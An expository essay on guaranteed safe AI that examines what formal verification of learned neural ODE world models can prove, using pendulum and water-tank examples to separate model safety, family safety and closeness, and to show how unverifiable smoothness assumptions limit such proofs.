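# What verifying low-dimensional learned dynamics implies for guaranteed safe AI based on world models

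## Neural ODEs, world models and guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for establishing the safety of AI systems by mathematical proof or by a bound on the probability of harm, whereas developers now rely mostly on testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically what an AI system's actions do to the world, and a safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

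Researchers already do something similar for small physical systems. They fit a neural network to recordings of a system, typically one with two to seven variables, and then prove that the fitted model never enters a dangerous state. How useful the proof is depends on how closely the model matches the physical system, and the same is true of proofs about a world model of a hospital or an economy.

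### State, trajectory and reachable set

A pendulum's *state* at any moment is the pair (θ, v), where θ is its angle from the vertical and v is its angular velocity. Predicting its motion takes both numbers, because a pendulum swinging through the bottom has the same angle as one hanging there at rest but moves differently afterwards. The number of variables in the state is its *dimension*, which is two here.

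The physics enters through a rule that assigns to every state its rate of change. For a pendulum with friction the rule is

F(θ, v) = (v, −k sin θ − αv).

The angle changes at the rate v, while gravity (the term with k) and friction (the term with α) change the velocity. F is a *vector field*, which means it attaches an arrow to every point of the plane of states. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) uses a pendulum with a natural period of 12 and α = 0.2, which makes k about 0.274. If that pendulum starts at rest at 1 radian (57 degrees), the arrow is (0, −0.23), so the angle is not yet changing and the velocity is falling at a rate of 0.23. A tenth of a time unit later, the velocity is about −0.023 and the arrow has turned a little. Following the arrows traces a path called a *trajectory*. An equation that gives the rate of change of a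 state like this is an ordinary differential equation, or ODE, and a program that traces its trajectories in small steps is an ODE solver.

Safety questions rarely concern one trajectory, because nobody knows the starting state exactly. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) describes a standard test problem from ARCH, an annual competition for verification tools. A neural network controls an inverted pendulum that may start at any angle from 1.0 to 1.2 radians with any velocity from 0 to 0.2. The run lasts 20 steps of length 0.05, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from the tenth step to the last. Simulation cannot prove that the network always succeeds, because there are infinitely many possible starting states.

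Whether the system is safe depends on its *reachable set*, which contains all the states it can get to from the given starting states within the *horizon*, the length of time that the claim covers. If the reachable set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe over that horizon (*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey). Computing the set exactly is usually infeasible, so tools compute a larger set that encloses it. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, call such a result sound but incomplete, because the computed set includes every state the system can reach but may also include states it can't. If the computed set contains no unsafe states, the system is proven safe over the horizon. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may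 never reach them.

### Fitting a neural ODE to data

A neural ODE is a differential equation whose vector field is a neural network. It can model a system for which we have recordings but no equations. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova et al., 2018) derived the idea from networks whose layers each add a correction to a list of numbers. As the layers become more numerous and the corrections smaller, the way the list changes from layer to layer approaches the solution of a differential equation. Engineers can use a neural ODE as a compact replacement for many layers or as a model of a physical process, and the second use is the one that raises safety questions.

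To fit the network, one starts the solver at a recorded state, lets it follow the arrows of the current network, and compares the predicted states x̂ with the recorded states x at the same times. The loss is the average of ‖x̂ − x‖² over these pairs. One then uses calculus to find how to shift the network's weights so that the loss falls, and repeats the procedure. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) give a typical set-up in *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs*, for a model of two competing species. They generated 100 trajectories, recorded each at 101 moments, and cut 80 of them into windows of ten prediction steps for training. Each window begins at an observed state, so that errors do not build up along the whole trajectory during training. For the pendulum above, the training set was 25 simulated trajectories of 40 steps each, and the network took θ and v as inputs and returned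 their rates of change.

A universal approximation theorem justifies using a neural network to model physics that nobody has written down. For any continuous vector field on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, some network with finitely many units stays within that tolerance of the field at every point of the region. Pacifico and colleagues prove a version in which the network also matches the field exactly at a few chosen points.

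The theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but not that training will find it, as the paper's experiments show. They compared an ordinary network with one of the same size that was forced to have the correct equilibria (the states at which nothing changes). On 10,000 data points, the ordinary network's typical error was about 0.0029 and the constrained network's was about 0.00058. Neither error changed with five times as much data. Every constrained network is also a possible setting of the ordinary one, so ordinary training missed an available network with about one-fifth the error.

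Modellers who know part of the physics can keep it and have the network learn only the rest. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) writes the vector field as the sum of a known term and a learned term, which tends to generalise better outside the recorded data.

### Two meanings of "world model"

In machine learning, a world model is a learned simulator. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the idea to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who proposed that an agent could plan inside a simulator learned from its own experience. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a map from a state and an action to a probability distribution over future states. A neural ODE of a pendulum with a motor on its pivot is a simple special case, in which the action is the torque and the distribution gives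 one future state probability 1.

Most current world models start from images and are not given the system's state, so they have to infer one or do without it. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes a *latent world model* as an encoder, which compresses observations into an internal list of numbers, and a learned dynamics model, which predicts how that list changes under an action. For a pendulum, the encoder needs several successive frames, because a single frame shows the angle but not the velocity. Other systems skip the compact state and generate the next video frames directly. Wang and colleagues examined 163 implementations and found only six that let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Without that access, safety properties are harder to prove. For example, a rule that a car must stay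 two metres from pedestrians is stated in terms of distance, which a video model does not output directly.

Formal verification, which proves programs and circuits correct, has its own, older notion of an environment model. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure, in which a tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, with a counterexample if the answer is no. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes this as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P given the environment E. People usually write the environment model themselves and include more behaviours than can really occur, so that a proof covering all of them also covers the real ones.

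Suppose the pendulum's friction coefficient α is uncertain. A machine-learning model will contain whatever value fits the data best, say 0.2. An environment model for verification might let α be anything between 0.1 and 0.3, and a proof would have to hold for every value in that range. People judge a learned model by its average prediction accuracy, which barely drops if the model misses a rare event. The same omission ruins an environment model, because the proof then doesn't cover the very event that may cause harm. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes a related point about driving. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility drops during a journey.

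Seshia and colleagues warn that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and that an environment model that permits nearly everything will produce so many false alarms that verification is useless. Wing notes that however careful the modelling, one has to assume that E is correct.

### The three components and Definition 3.1

In guaranteed safe AI, the world model has to describe the world adequately and support a proof, even when it is learned. Dalrymple and colleagues think that engineers can write adequate world models by hand for some controlled settings, such as aircraft controllers. For AI systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or fragile ecosystems, they expect that machine learning or some other automatic method will often have to produce the model.

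"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a world model because without one a verifier can only check how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs, and harm usually comes from what the outputs cause. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The system accepts or rejects a sequence, but whether that decision is safe depends on what the resulting molecule does in a living body. The world model therefore describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins.

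Their Definition 3.1 sets three criteria. The safety specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification *with respect to the world model*. This may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that becomes exact only as computation grows without limit. Finally, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximate them conservatively. Like the enlarged reachable set, a conservative overapproximation allows at least everything that can happen, and perhaps more. The model need not describe the whole world, since the detail required depends on the specification and on where the AI system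 operates.

In the formal definition, given in an appendix, a world model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A set allows for Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability is justified. For example, if the friction lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and nobody can say how likely each value is, the set contains one distribution for each value. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the AI system meets the definition if the result falls in a permissible range.

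The symbols in the formal version refer only to the policy, the model, the specification and the verifier, not to the true system, the real process that the model describes. The connection to reality depends on the third criterion of the informal definition, which the verifier does not check. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the world model, which they grade on a scale from 0 to 5, and they want monitors to watch for signs of inaccuracy while the AI system runs. Critics doubt that anyone can meet the criterion for an open-ended environment.

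### Why a pendulum is worth studying

A verified neural ODE has the same three parts. The fitted vector field F̂ is the world model, a statement such as "the angle stays below 1.5 radians for ten time units" is the specification, and a reachability tool is the verifier. The third criterion also has a precise counterpart. Let the *model error* ε be the largest difference between F̂ and the true vector field F anywhere in the region of interest. A model that allows every vector field within ε of F̂ includes F, and so overapproximates the true system, as recommended in Definition 3.1.

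The small case is useful because researchers can generate the data from equations they know and then measure the error directly. In the experiment with two competing species, the ordinary network fitted to trajectories predicted the later part of new trajectories to within about 0.001. But at the equilibria, where the true rate of change is zero, the mismatch in its vector field was about 1.3, which the trajectory predictions alone would not have revealed. The mismatch probably arose because trajectories soon leave an unstable equilibrium and so supply little data near it.

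Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used known equations in the same way to test three families of latent world models on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a two-jointed arm, each with at most six state variables. Some models earned high rewards but predicted the internal state poorly. With images as input, predictions for the cart and pole diverged from the true path within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do not treat these systems as a stand-in for harder ones. Good results on them would not show that a method scales, but if a method fails on a pendulum, there is little reason to trust it with a harder system such as traffic.

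The evidence from small systems is therefore stronger when a step fails than when it succeeds. It bears on how much people must know about ε before a proof about F̂ supports a claim about F, and on whether they can still learn that much when the state grows from two numbers to the very many that a model of a hospital or a city would need. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI must address both questions.

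## What a proof about a learned model does and does not show

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a water tank as a test problem. Water runs in at a constant rate and drains faster the fuller the tank is. The state is the water level x, and the vector field is F(x) = 1.5 − √x, so the level settles at 2.25, where inflow and outflow balance. Suppose an engineer who doesn't have this equation fits a model to recordings and gets F̂(x) = 1.45 − √x, which slightly underestimates the net inflow. In the model, the level settles at about 2.10. If the level starts at 2 and the tank overflows at 2.2, a verifier can correctly prove that the model never overflows, but the real tank overflows after about five time units.

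It helps to keep three claims apart:

- *Model safety*: no trajectory of F̂ that begins in the given starting set reaches an unsafe state within the horizon.
- *Family safety*: the same holds for every system whose vector field stays within ε of F̂.
- *Closeness*: the true vector field F stays within ε of F̂ at every state in the region of interest.

Family safety and closeness together imply that the true system is safe for as long as it remains in the region. Model safety alone implies nothing about the true system. In the example, F and F̂ differ by exactly 0.05 everywhere, so closeness holds with ε = 0.05. Family safety fails because the family includes the real tank, which is unsafe, so a verifier that checked the whole family would not certify safety. If the rim were at 2.3, every member of the family would be safe, including the real tank, because the fastest-filling member settles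 at 2.25.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, the verifier establishes model safety if the world model is a single function, and family safety if it is a set of possibilities. Closeness corresponds to the third criterion, which requires the model to cover all relevant future effects.

### What neural ODE verifiers prove

A reachability tool for neural ODEs takes a network as input and proves that the model is safe. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues released NNVODE, a verifier for networks that combine differential equations with ordinary layers. They prove soundness relative to the network, and their definition of soundness includes neither the training data nor the system that produced the data.

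The NNVODE test problems were small, and run times rose quickly with longer horizons and extra state variables. For a nonlinear spiral with two state variables and a horizon of 10 time units, NNVODE needed about 46 seconds, while Flow\*, an established tool for hand-written equations, did not finish within the two-hour limit. For a cart that balances a pole, with starting values uncertain by only 0.0001, NNVODE took 68 seconds to cover a horizon of 0.1 and 835 seconds to cover a horizon of 2. Adding one artificial variable to a model of a damped oscillator raised the fastest method's run time from 34 to 146 seconds, and adding two raised it to 441. Three other NNVODE methods, some of which compute slightly tighter sets, exceeded the limit with two extra variables.

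In one experiment, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues came close to testing how well a learned model matches the system it represents. They checked a neural network controller that has to keep a car a safe distance from the car ahead, using the original benchmark's motion equations and two neural ODEs fitted to simulations. The three reachable sets were similar, and all three runs proved the controller safe. The run with the linear neural ODE took 0.86 seconds, compared with 14.9 for the original equations and 998.7 for the nonlinear neural ODE. The agreement is reassuring, but it does not give a value for ε, and the comparison was possible only because the benchmark came with equations. An engineer with only the recorded data could have compared the two learned models with each other, but both could share any fault in the data.

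The other early approach attaches a probability to its result. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, enclose the reachable set at each moment in an ellipsoid. Their algorithm, stochastic Lagrangian reachability, determines the ellipsoid's size by sampling starting states from the surface of a ball, following the network's trajectories from them, and searching for the trajectory that ends farthest from the central one. Around each sample, a Lipschitz constant (the most that a function's output can change per unit change in its input) rules out a small patch where no much larger distance can occur. The algorithm stops once the patches are likely enough to cover the worst starting state. A confidence of 99% therefore means a 1% chance that the random search missed the network's worst starting state, and it does not give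 the probability that the physical system stays inside the ellipsoid.

The number of samples that Gruenbacher and colleagues need grows exponentially with the dimension n, through a factor (δ/r)²ⁿ, where δ is the radius of the starting ball and r is the smallest patch radius. If r is a tenth of δ, the factor is ten thousand for two state variables and 10¹⁴ for seven. By comparison, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the bound on the number of samples. Their paper is purely theoretical, but a later tool, GoTube, implements an improved version. In tests by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, GoTube took 106 seconds on the nonlinear spiral and 3,066 seconds on the cart and pole at horizon 2. JuliaReach, a competing deterministic tool, took 36 seconds on the same cart and pole problem.

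Later work has made these computations faster and tighter, mostly without changing which claim they establish. *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) does transfer a safety proof, but only from one network to another. A residual network, or ResNet, adds a correction f(u) to its input u, which is the same as following a neural ODE's arrow in one big step. The two outputs differ by exactly ½f′(x)f(x) at some state x along the continuous path. The paper bounds this expression over all states the path can visit, widens one network's output set by the bound, and checks whether the widened set is safe. If it is, the other network is safe too. This is the family safety plus closeness argument, and it works because both networks are formulas that a computer can analyse. *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sayed, 2026) reports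 that the new bound is about 16 million times tighter than the previous one, but still describes neural ODEs as barely studied for safety and formal guarantees. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) introduces a companion method that encloses the states in simple boxes, which is faster but gives looser sets.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) analyzes the largest systems. Running on a graphics processor, its tool bounded the motion of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. Along the position coordinates, the reachable sets it computed were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs, which can only underestimate the true width. However, Shen and Chou treat the quadrotor dynamics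 as known equations and use learned models for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block, where no good equations exist. They write that the guarantees for those tasks hold "with respect to the learned dynamics", and suggest that users enlarge the reachable sets with error bounds calibrated on data.

Shen and Chou also add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the computed reachable sets, so that training favours models that are easy to verify. The resulting sets were much tighter, though the model was slightly less accurate. They also sent 64 sampled starting states from each test set through the true dynamics, and the spread of the resulting paths was close to the size of the certified sets. Such samples can expose a bad model, but they can't prove that a model is close to the true dynamics. The penalty gives no reason to expect a smaller ε, so making the proof easier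 in this way doesn't make it more informative about the block.

Even proving that the model is safe has limits that better engineering can't remove. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) analyses neural ODEs with five state variables and piecewise-linear vector fields, followed in discrete steps. Deciding whether a trajectory enters a given region within T steps is NP-complete when run time is measured against T itself, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is harder still (NEXP-complete) when run time is measured against the number of digits in T, and with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve it in every case. These are worst-case results, and a particular pendulum may be easy to verify, but they suggest that the steep rise in run time with the horizon is partly a property of the problem.

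### Closeness when the equations are known

Researchers can prove closeness when they have the true equations. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, do so in order to verify systems whose equations are awkward to analyse directly. They train a network N to imitate a known vector field f over a region and prove that the two never differ by more than ε there. In place of f they then verify the system

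dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where the disturbance d may take any permitted value at any moment. This describes the whole family of systems within ε of N. The proof that the family contains the true system takes only a few lines. Take any trajectory of f, and at each moment let d be the difference between its actual velocity and the velocity that N assigns to that state. Closeness guarantees that this d is never larger than ε, so the trajectory is one that the disturbed network can also follow. If no trajectory of the disturbed network reaches an unsafe state, no trajectory of f does. The reverse need not hold, because the family also contains systems that behave worse than f.

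*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) states the general requirement that an abstraction keep every behaviour of the original model while being easier to analyse. Abate and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the original model f by adding a disturbance of size up to δ, and then require the abstraction N to stay within ε − δ of f. An engineer who trusts a textbook equation only to within δ can include that uncertainty in the proof, but the value of δ has to come from elsewhere.

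N and ε come from alternating training with checking. Training fits the network to sampled states. Then dReal, a solver for logical formulas about real numbers, searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds the tolerance. If it finds one, that state and some neighbours join the training data and the cycle repeats. If it rules out every state, that proves closeness. No neural ODE verifier at the time accepted a disturbance term, so Abate and colleagues verified family safety indirectly. They used networks of ReLU units, which are either off or linear, so the region divides into polygons or polyhedra with a linear vector field in each. They passed these pieces to SpaceEx, a tool for systems that switch between linear rules.

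A neural network that approximates known equations can be easier to verify than the equations themselves. On a system with nested exponential and sine terms, the error bounds of Flow\* blew up before the end of the horizon, but the neural abstraction succeeded in 308 seconds. It also succeeded on two systems whose slopes become infinite at some states, which Flow\* could not handle. On a simplified jet engine, however, it took 215 seconds, while Flow\* took 1.3. All these systems had at most three state variables, and the networks had at most 28 hidden units. Most of the time went into proving that the networks were close to the original equations.

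Mathiesen and colleagues speed up that step by replacing f with straight-line approximations whose errors they can bound. For example, the rate of change of the velocity of the pendulum from earlier is −0.274 sin θ − 0.2v. Suppose the region runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in both θ and v, and the tolerance ε is 0.01.

The method starts with one box covering the region. It computes the value and slope of f at the box's centre, which define a linear approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion). It also bounds the remainder, the largest difference between f and this approximation inside the box. Because sin θ is the only nonlinear term in f, the remainder is at most ½ × 0.274 × h² in a box that extends h either side of its centre in θ. For h = 1.5 that is 0.31 in each direction, far more than the tolerance allows, so the method splits the box in half along θ. Splitting along v would not reduce the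 remainder, because f is linear in v. After three rounds of halving there are eight boxes, each with h = 0.1875 and a remainder of at most 0.0048.

The remainder takes up 0.0048 of the 0.01 tolerance, so the method next checks that the network stays within 0.0052 of the linear function throughout the box. Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, either proves this bound or returns a state that violates it. If it returns a state, the method evaluates the true f there. If the network's error exceeds 0.01, the state is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the linear approximation was too coarse, and the method splits the box and tries again. The boxes are independent, so many processors can share the work, and a failure in one box doesn't invalidate the certificates for the others.

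Mathiesen and colleagues compared this method with dReal on networks with three layers of 64 units, giving dReal an hour for each. These are some of the results:

| System | Inputs to the network | Time, Mathiesen and colleagues | Time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19.27 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 48.76 s | over 1 hour |
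| Steam governor | 3 | 69.47 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 94.51 s | over 1 hour |

The spacecraft model has seven inputs: five state variables and two controls, the strength and angle of the thrust. Verifying it took only about twice as long as verifying the two-dimensional Van der Pol oscillator, largely because the angle around the Earth appears in none of its equations and two of the five equations are linear, so the method can leave many dimensions unsplit. A system whose seven inputs all interacted nonlinearly would take far longer to verify.

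A closeness proof is more useful when ε is smaller. For the water tank, the network of 12 units has a certified ε of 0.097, and the larger network has one of 0.007. The network may differ from the tank by up to ε, and the family may differ from the network by up to another ε, so the family can include tanks whose net inflow exceeds the true one by 2ε. For the larger network, no tank in the family settles above a level of 2.29, so a verifier can certify a rim at 2.3. For the smaller network, the family may include tanks that settle as high as 2.87, so a proof for a rim at 2.5 may fail even though the real tank is safe.

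The meaning of a proof that a model is accurate also depends on what the model is compared with. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. They then trained a network with 66,947 parameters to copy it, and set out to certify that the copy's prediction for one time step stays within ε = 0.6 of the original's, in a region 60 units wide along each axis. The run took 89 hours and 13 minutes and processed 3,504,327 boxes. The Lorenz equations contain only two nonlinear terms, both simple products, but the copy was compared with the large network, which lacks this simple structure. The certificate therefore bounds only the difference between the two networks. It doesn't bound how far either is from the Lorenz equations, and the same method couldn't do so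 for a system whose equations are unknown.

In another experiment, checking a network's closeness to the true system showed where its predictions could fail, which its validation score did not. The network predicts the next 50 states of a two-variable system using Koopman theory, which looks for coordinates in which a nonlinear system evolves linearly. It learned from 10,500 trajectories and reached a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, a typical error of about 0.045. The system has an exact solution, so the researchers could check whether the predictions stayed within 0.1 of it throughout the region. In 163 seconds the method certified 99.03% of the region and found 29 violations. All of them came from two starting states near a corner of the region, each of which led to bad predictions at many later times. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that training data are often thin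 in the corners. An engineer could use the map of certified boxes to keep the system out of the uncertified part.

All these closeness proofs treat written equations, or a reference network, as the true system. This is legitimate for a benchmark, because the equations define the system. But 1.5 − √x only approximates a physical tank, and someone has to measure how well it fits. So closeness is easiest to prove when the equations are already known, which is when a learned model is least needed as a source of knowledge.

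### From data to a safety claim

Without equations, the hard part of the method is bounding F inside a box. Mathiesen and colleagues note that they don't strictly need a formula for F, because any pair of linear functions that enclose it will do. Their appendix builds such a pair from a Lipschitz constant L. If F is observed at the centre of a box that extends a distance h either side in each dimension, then F stays within L × h of the observed value throughout the box.

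This bound is much weaker than the Taylor expansion because it ignores the slope of F. For the pendulum, L is 1 if distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, since the first component of the arrow is v itself. Keeping the uncertainty near 0.005, as the eight boxes did, now requires boxes 0.01 wide. That means 300 boxes along each axis, or 90,000 in all, and each needs an exact measurement of the arrow at its centre.

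The engineer also has to know L. An engineer who has the equations can calculate it, but measurements at separate points don't rule out a sharp change between them. For an unknown system, a value of L is therefore an assumption about how abruptly the system can vary, called a *regularity premise*.

The safety argument then has three steps. First, data give F at finitely many states, usually with some noise, and the regularity premise limits what F can do between those states. Together they bound the model error ε over the region. Second, the bound on ε limits the *trajectory error*, the distance between the predicted path and the true one, which can grow with the horizon. Third, the reachable set of F̂, widened by the trajectory error, must contain no unsafe state. A tool that verifies the disturbed system N(x) + d handles the last two steps together, since the disturbance acts at every moment.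 A tool that verifies only F̂ skips the trajectory error, which amounts to assuming that ε is zero.

Checking the final proof will not reveal a mistake made early in this sequence. Suppose the engineer with the water tank uses too small a value of L and concludes that ε is 0.01, when it is really 0.05. The fastest-filling tank in the family then settles at about 2.13. The verifier correctly proves that no tank in the family overflows a rim at 2.2, but the real tank is not in the family and does overflow.

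## Assumptions about smoothness that data cannot confirm

The engineer's water-tank proof relied on a Lipschitz constant L that was too small. More measurements might not have revealed the error, because any finite set of measurements leaves gaps.

### A spike between the measurements

Suppose the engineer measures the tank's net inflow, without any noise, at 21 levels: 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 3.0. The tank obeys F(x) = 1.5 − √x. Now imagine a second tank that obeys

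G(x) = F(x) + L × d(x),

where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest measured level and L is any positive number. At a measured level d is zero, so F and G agree on all 21 measurements. Between two neighbouring levels G rises to a spike of height L × 0.05. With L = 1 the spikes are 0.05 high, and with L = 1,000 they are 50 high. Unless something limits L, the measurements put no limit at all on the net inflow at an unmeasured level.

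Even a low spike can determine whether a tank overflows. The first tank settles at 2.25, so it never overflows a rim at 2.28. The second tank, with L = 1, settles at about 2.29 and overflows. A model fitted to the 21 measurements would be the same whichever tank produced them, so a safety proof about that model would be correct for one tank and wrong for the other.

The damage is limited here because the system has only one state variable. The engineer measured a net outflow at level 2.3, and a level that changes continuously cannot rise past a point where it is falling. With two or more variables, a trajectory can pass between the measured states. Closer measurements shrink d, but a larger L makes the spike as high as before. Noise makes the problem worse because G then has to match the measurements only roughly.

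### The bound from the nearest sample

A regularity premise closes the gaps. Assume that F changes by at most L_F per unit of distance, and let L_F̂ be the corresponding constant for the model F̂. Take any state x, and let x̄ be the nearest measured state, at distance d. The error at x is then at most the sum of three differences:

‖F(x) − F̂(x)‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x̄)‖ + ‖F(x̄) − F̂(x̄)‖ + ‖F̂(x̄) − F̂(x)‖.

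The first difference is at most L_F × d and the last is at most L_F̂ × d. The middle one is the model's error at the nearest sample, which the engineer can measure. So

error at x ≤ error at x̄ + (L_F + L_F̂) × d.

Between levels 1 and 3, neither the tank's true dynamics nor the earlier model F̂(x) = 1.45 − √x has a slope steeper than 0.5. The error at every measured level is 0.05 and no level is more than 0.05 from a measurement, so the error bound is 0.05 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.05 = 0.10, twice the true error.

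In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this bound on a regular grid, where every state lies within half a cell's diagonal of a grid point. They get L_F̂ from software that computes sound upper bounds for neural networks, which is possible because the network's formula is known. They have no such tool for L_F, and they assume it can be obtained from physics.

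*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) obtains a tighter bound by using the Lipschitz constant of the difference F − F̂, which is never larger than L_F + L_F̂ and may be far smaller. In its one-variable example, this constant is 0.192, the largest distance to a sample is 0.363 and the largest error at a sample is 0.116, so ε is 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116, or about 0.186. For the tank, F − F̂ is 0.05 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and the bound equals the true error. But the engineer cannot compute this constant from the network alone, because it also depends on the unknown F.

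### What observed slopes can and cannot establish

An observed slope is the difference between two measured values divided by the distance between their states, and L_F must be at least as large as every observed slope. The steepest in the tank is 0.488, between levels 1.0 and 1.1. This rules out a proposed constant of 0.4, but not 0.5, which is correct, or 50. More measurements can raise this lower bound on L_F but cannot provide an upper bound.

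Noisy data still give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and that bound is less certain. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that nobody can estimate an upper bound without sampling every input, because the constant is a maximum over all inputs. Keslin instead looks for the smallest constant for which some function still fits the noisy averages acceptably. With normally distributed noise, the result is a lower bound at a chosen confidence level, and it approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows.

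The lower limit that data place on a function's maximum slope can be well below the true value. *Nonparametric Regression, Confidence Regions and Regularization* (2007) gives an example that uses curvature instead of slope. For noisy data from a sine wave, the smallest maximum curvature consistent with the data was 117.7, about a quarter below the wave's true maximum of 157.9.

Convergence doesn't remove the difficulty, because nobody knows when the estimate has become good enough. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) describes "deceptive" functions, which look smoother in the data than they are. Some methods produce error bands that eventually hold for each function in a large class, but the sample size required depends on the unknown function. The paper calls bands "honest" only if the analyst can know that sample size in advance.

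Economists face the same obstacle when they estimate policy effects. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) cites earlier proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate the smoothness bound from data and still keep its promised coverage for every function allowed. A method that appears to avoid choosing a bound chooses one implicitly. The paper recommends using knowledge of the specific problem to set the bound beforehand.

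### Estimating the constant by extreme value statistics

Knuth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant of f − g, where f is the true system and g is the learned model, each mapping a state and a control to the next state. Their estimate has a stated probability of being high enough. They sample many random pairs of points, record the steepest slope among them, and repeat this to get a collection of maxima. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. If they follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, that limit equals the Lipschitz constant. The method fits this distribution to the maxima, runs a goodness-of-fit test, and uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the limit as the estimate.

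The guarantee requires a deterministic true system and independent samples, and the stated probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. The planner that uses the estimate also requires at least as many controls as state variables, which excludes even a pendulum with one motor. It plans only near the training data and corrects course at every step, which should keep the system within ε of the plan. It needs three Lipschitz constants, and each estimate exceeds the true constant with probability 0.975, so the overall guarantee holds with a probability of about 0.93.

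On a system with two state variables, Knuth and colleagues used 9,000 training points and 1,000 more for the estimate. The bound ε was 0.215, and the worst deviation over 70 runs was 0.199. An ordinary planner that ignored the model's limits deviated by 8.7 on average. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and ten million points in all, ε was 0.134 and the worst deviation was about 0.01. For a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to avoid a table, ε was 0.111 and the worst deviation over 20 plans was 0.107.

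No run broke the bound, but the runs tested only the states the robots visited, and the premise covers every state in the trusted region. Like observed slopes, the goodness-of-fit test is one-sided, since it can reject the Weibull distribution but cannot establish it. Suppose the water tank has a narrow dip in net inflow, 0.001 wide and 0.1 deep, centred at level 2.05. Net inflow turns negative there, so a filling tank stops just short of 2.05 and never reaches its normal level. The slope inside the dip is 200. If the engineer samples 1,000 random levels between 1 and 3, there is about a 61% chance that none falls in the dip. In that case, no observed slope exceeds 0.5, and the statistical fit does not reveal the dip.

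Researchers have debated a similar weakness in CLEVER, one of the methods on which Knuth and colleagues build. CLEVER samples a classifier's gradients to estimate how much an image must change to fool it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that this estimate can be too high when the gradients are uninformative. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that many random samples will probably escape the misleading region. It concedes that networks that round their inputs remain a concern, because rounding turns the function into a staircase that is flat at almost every sampled point. Knuth and colleagues compare pairs of points, so they can detect a step if some pair straddles it.

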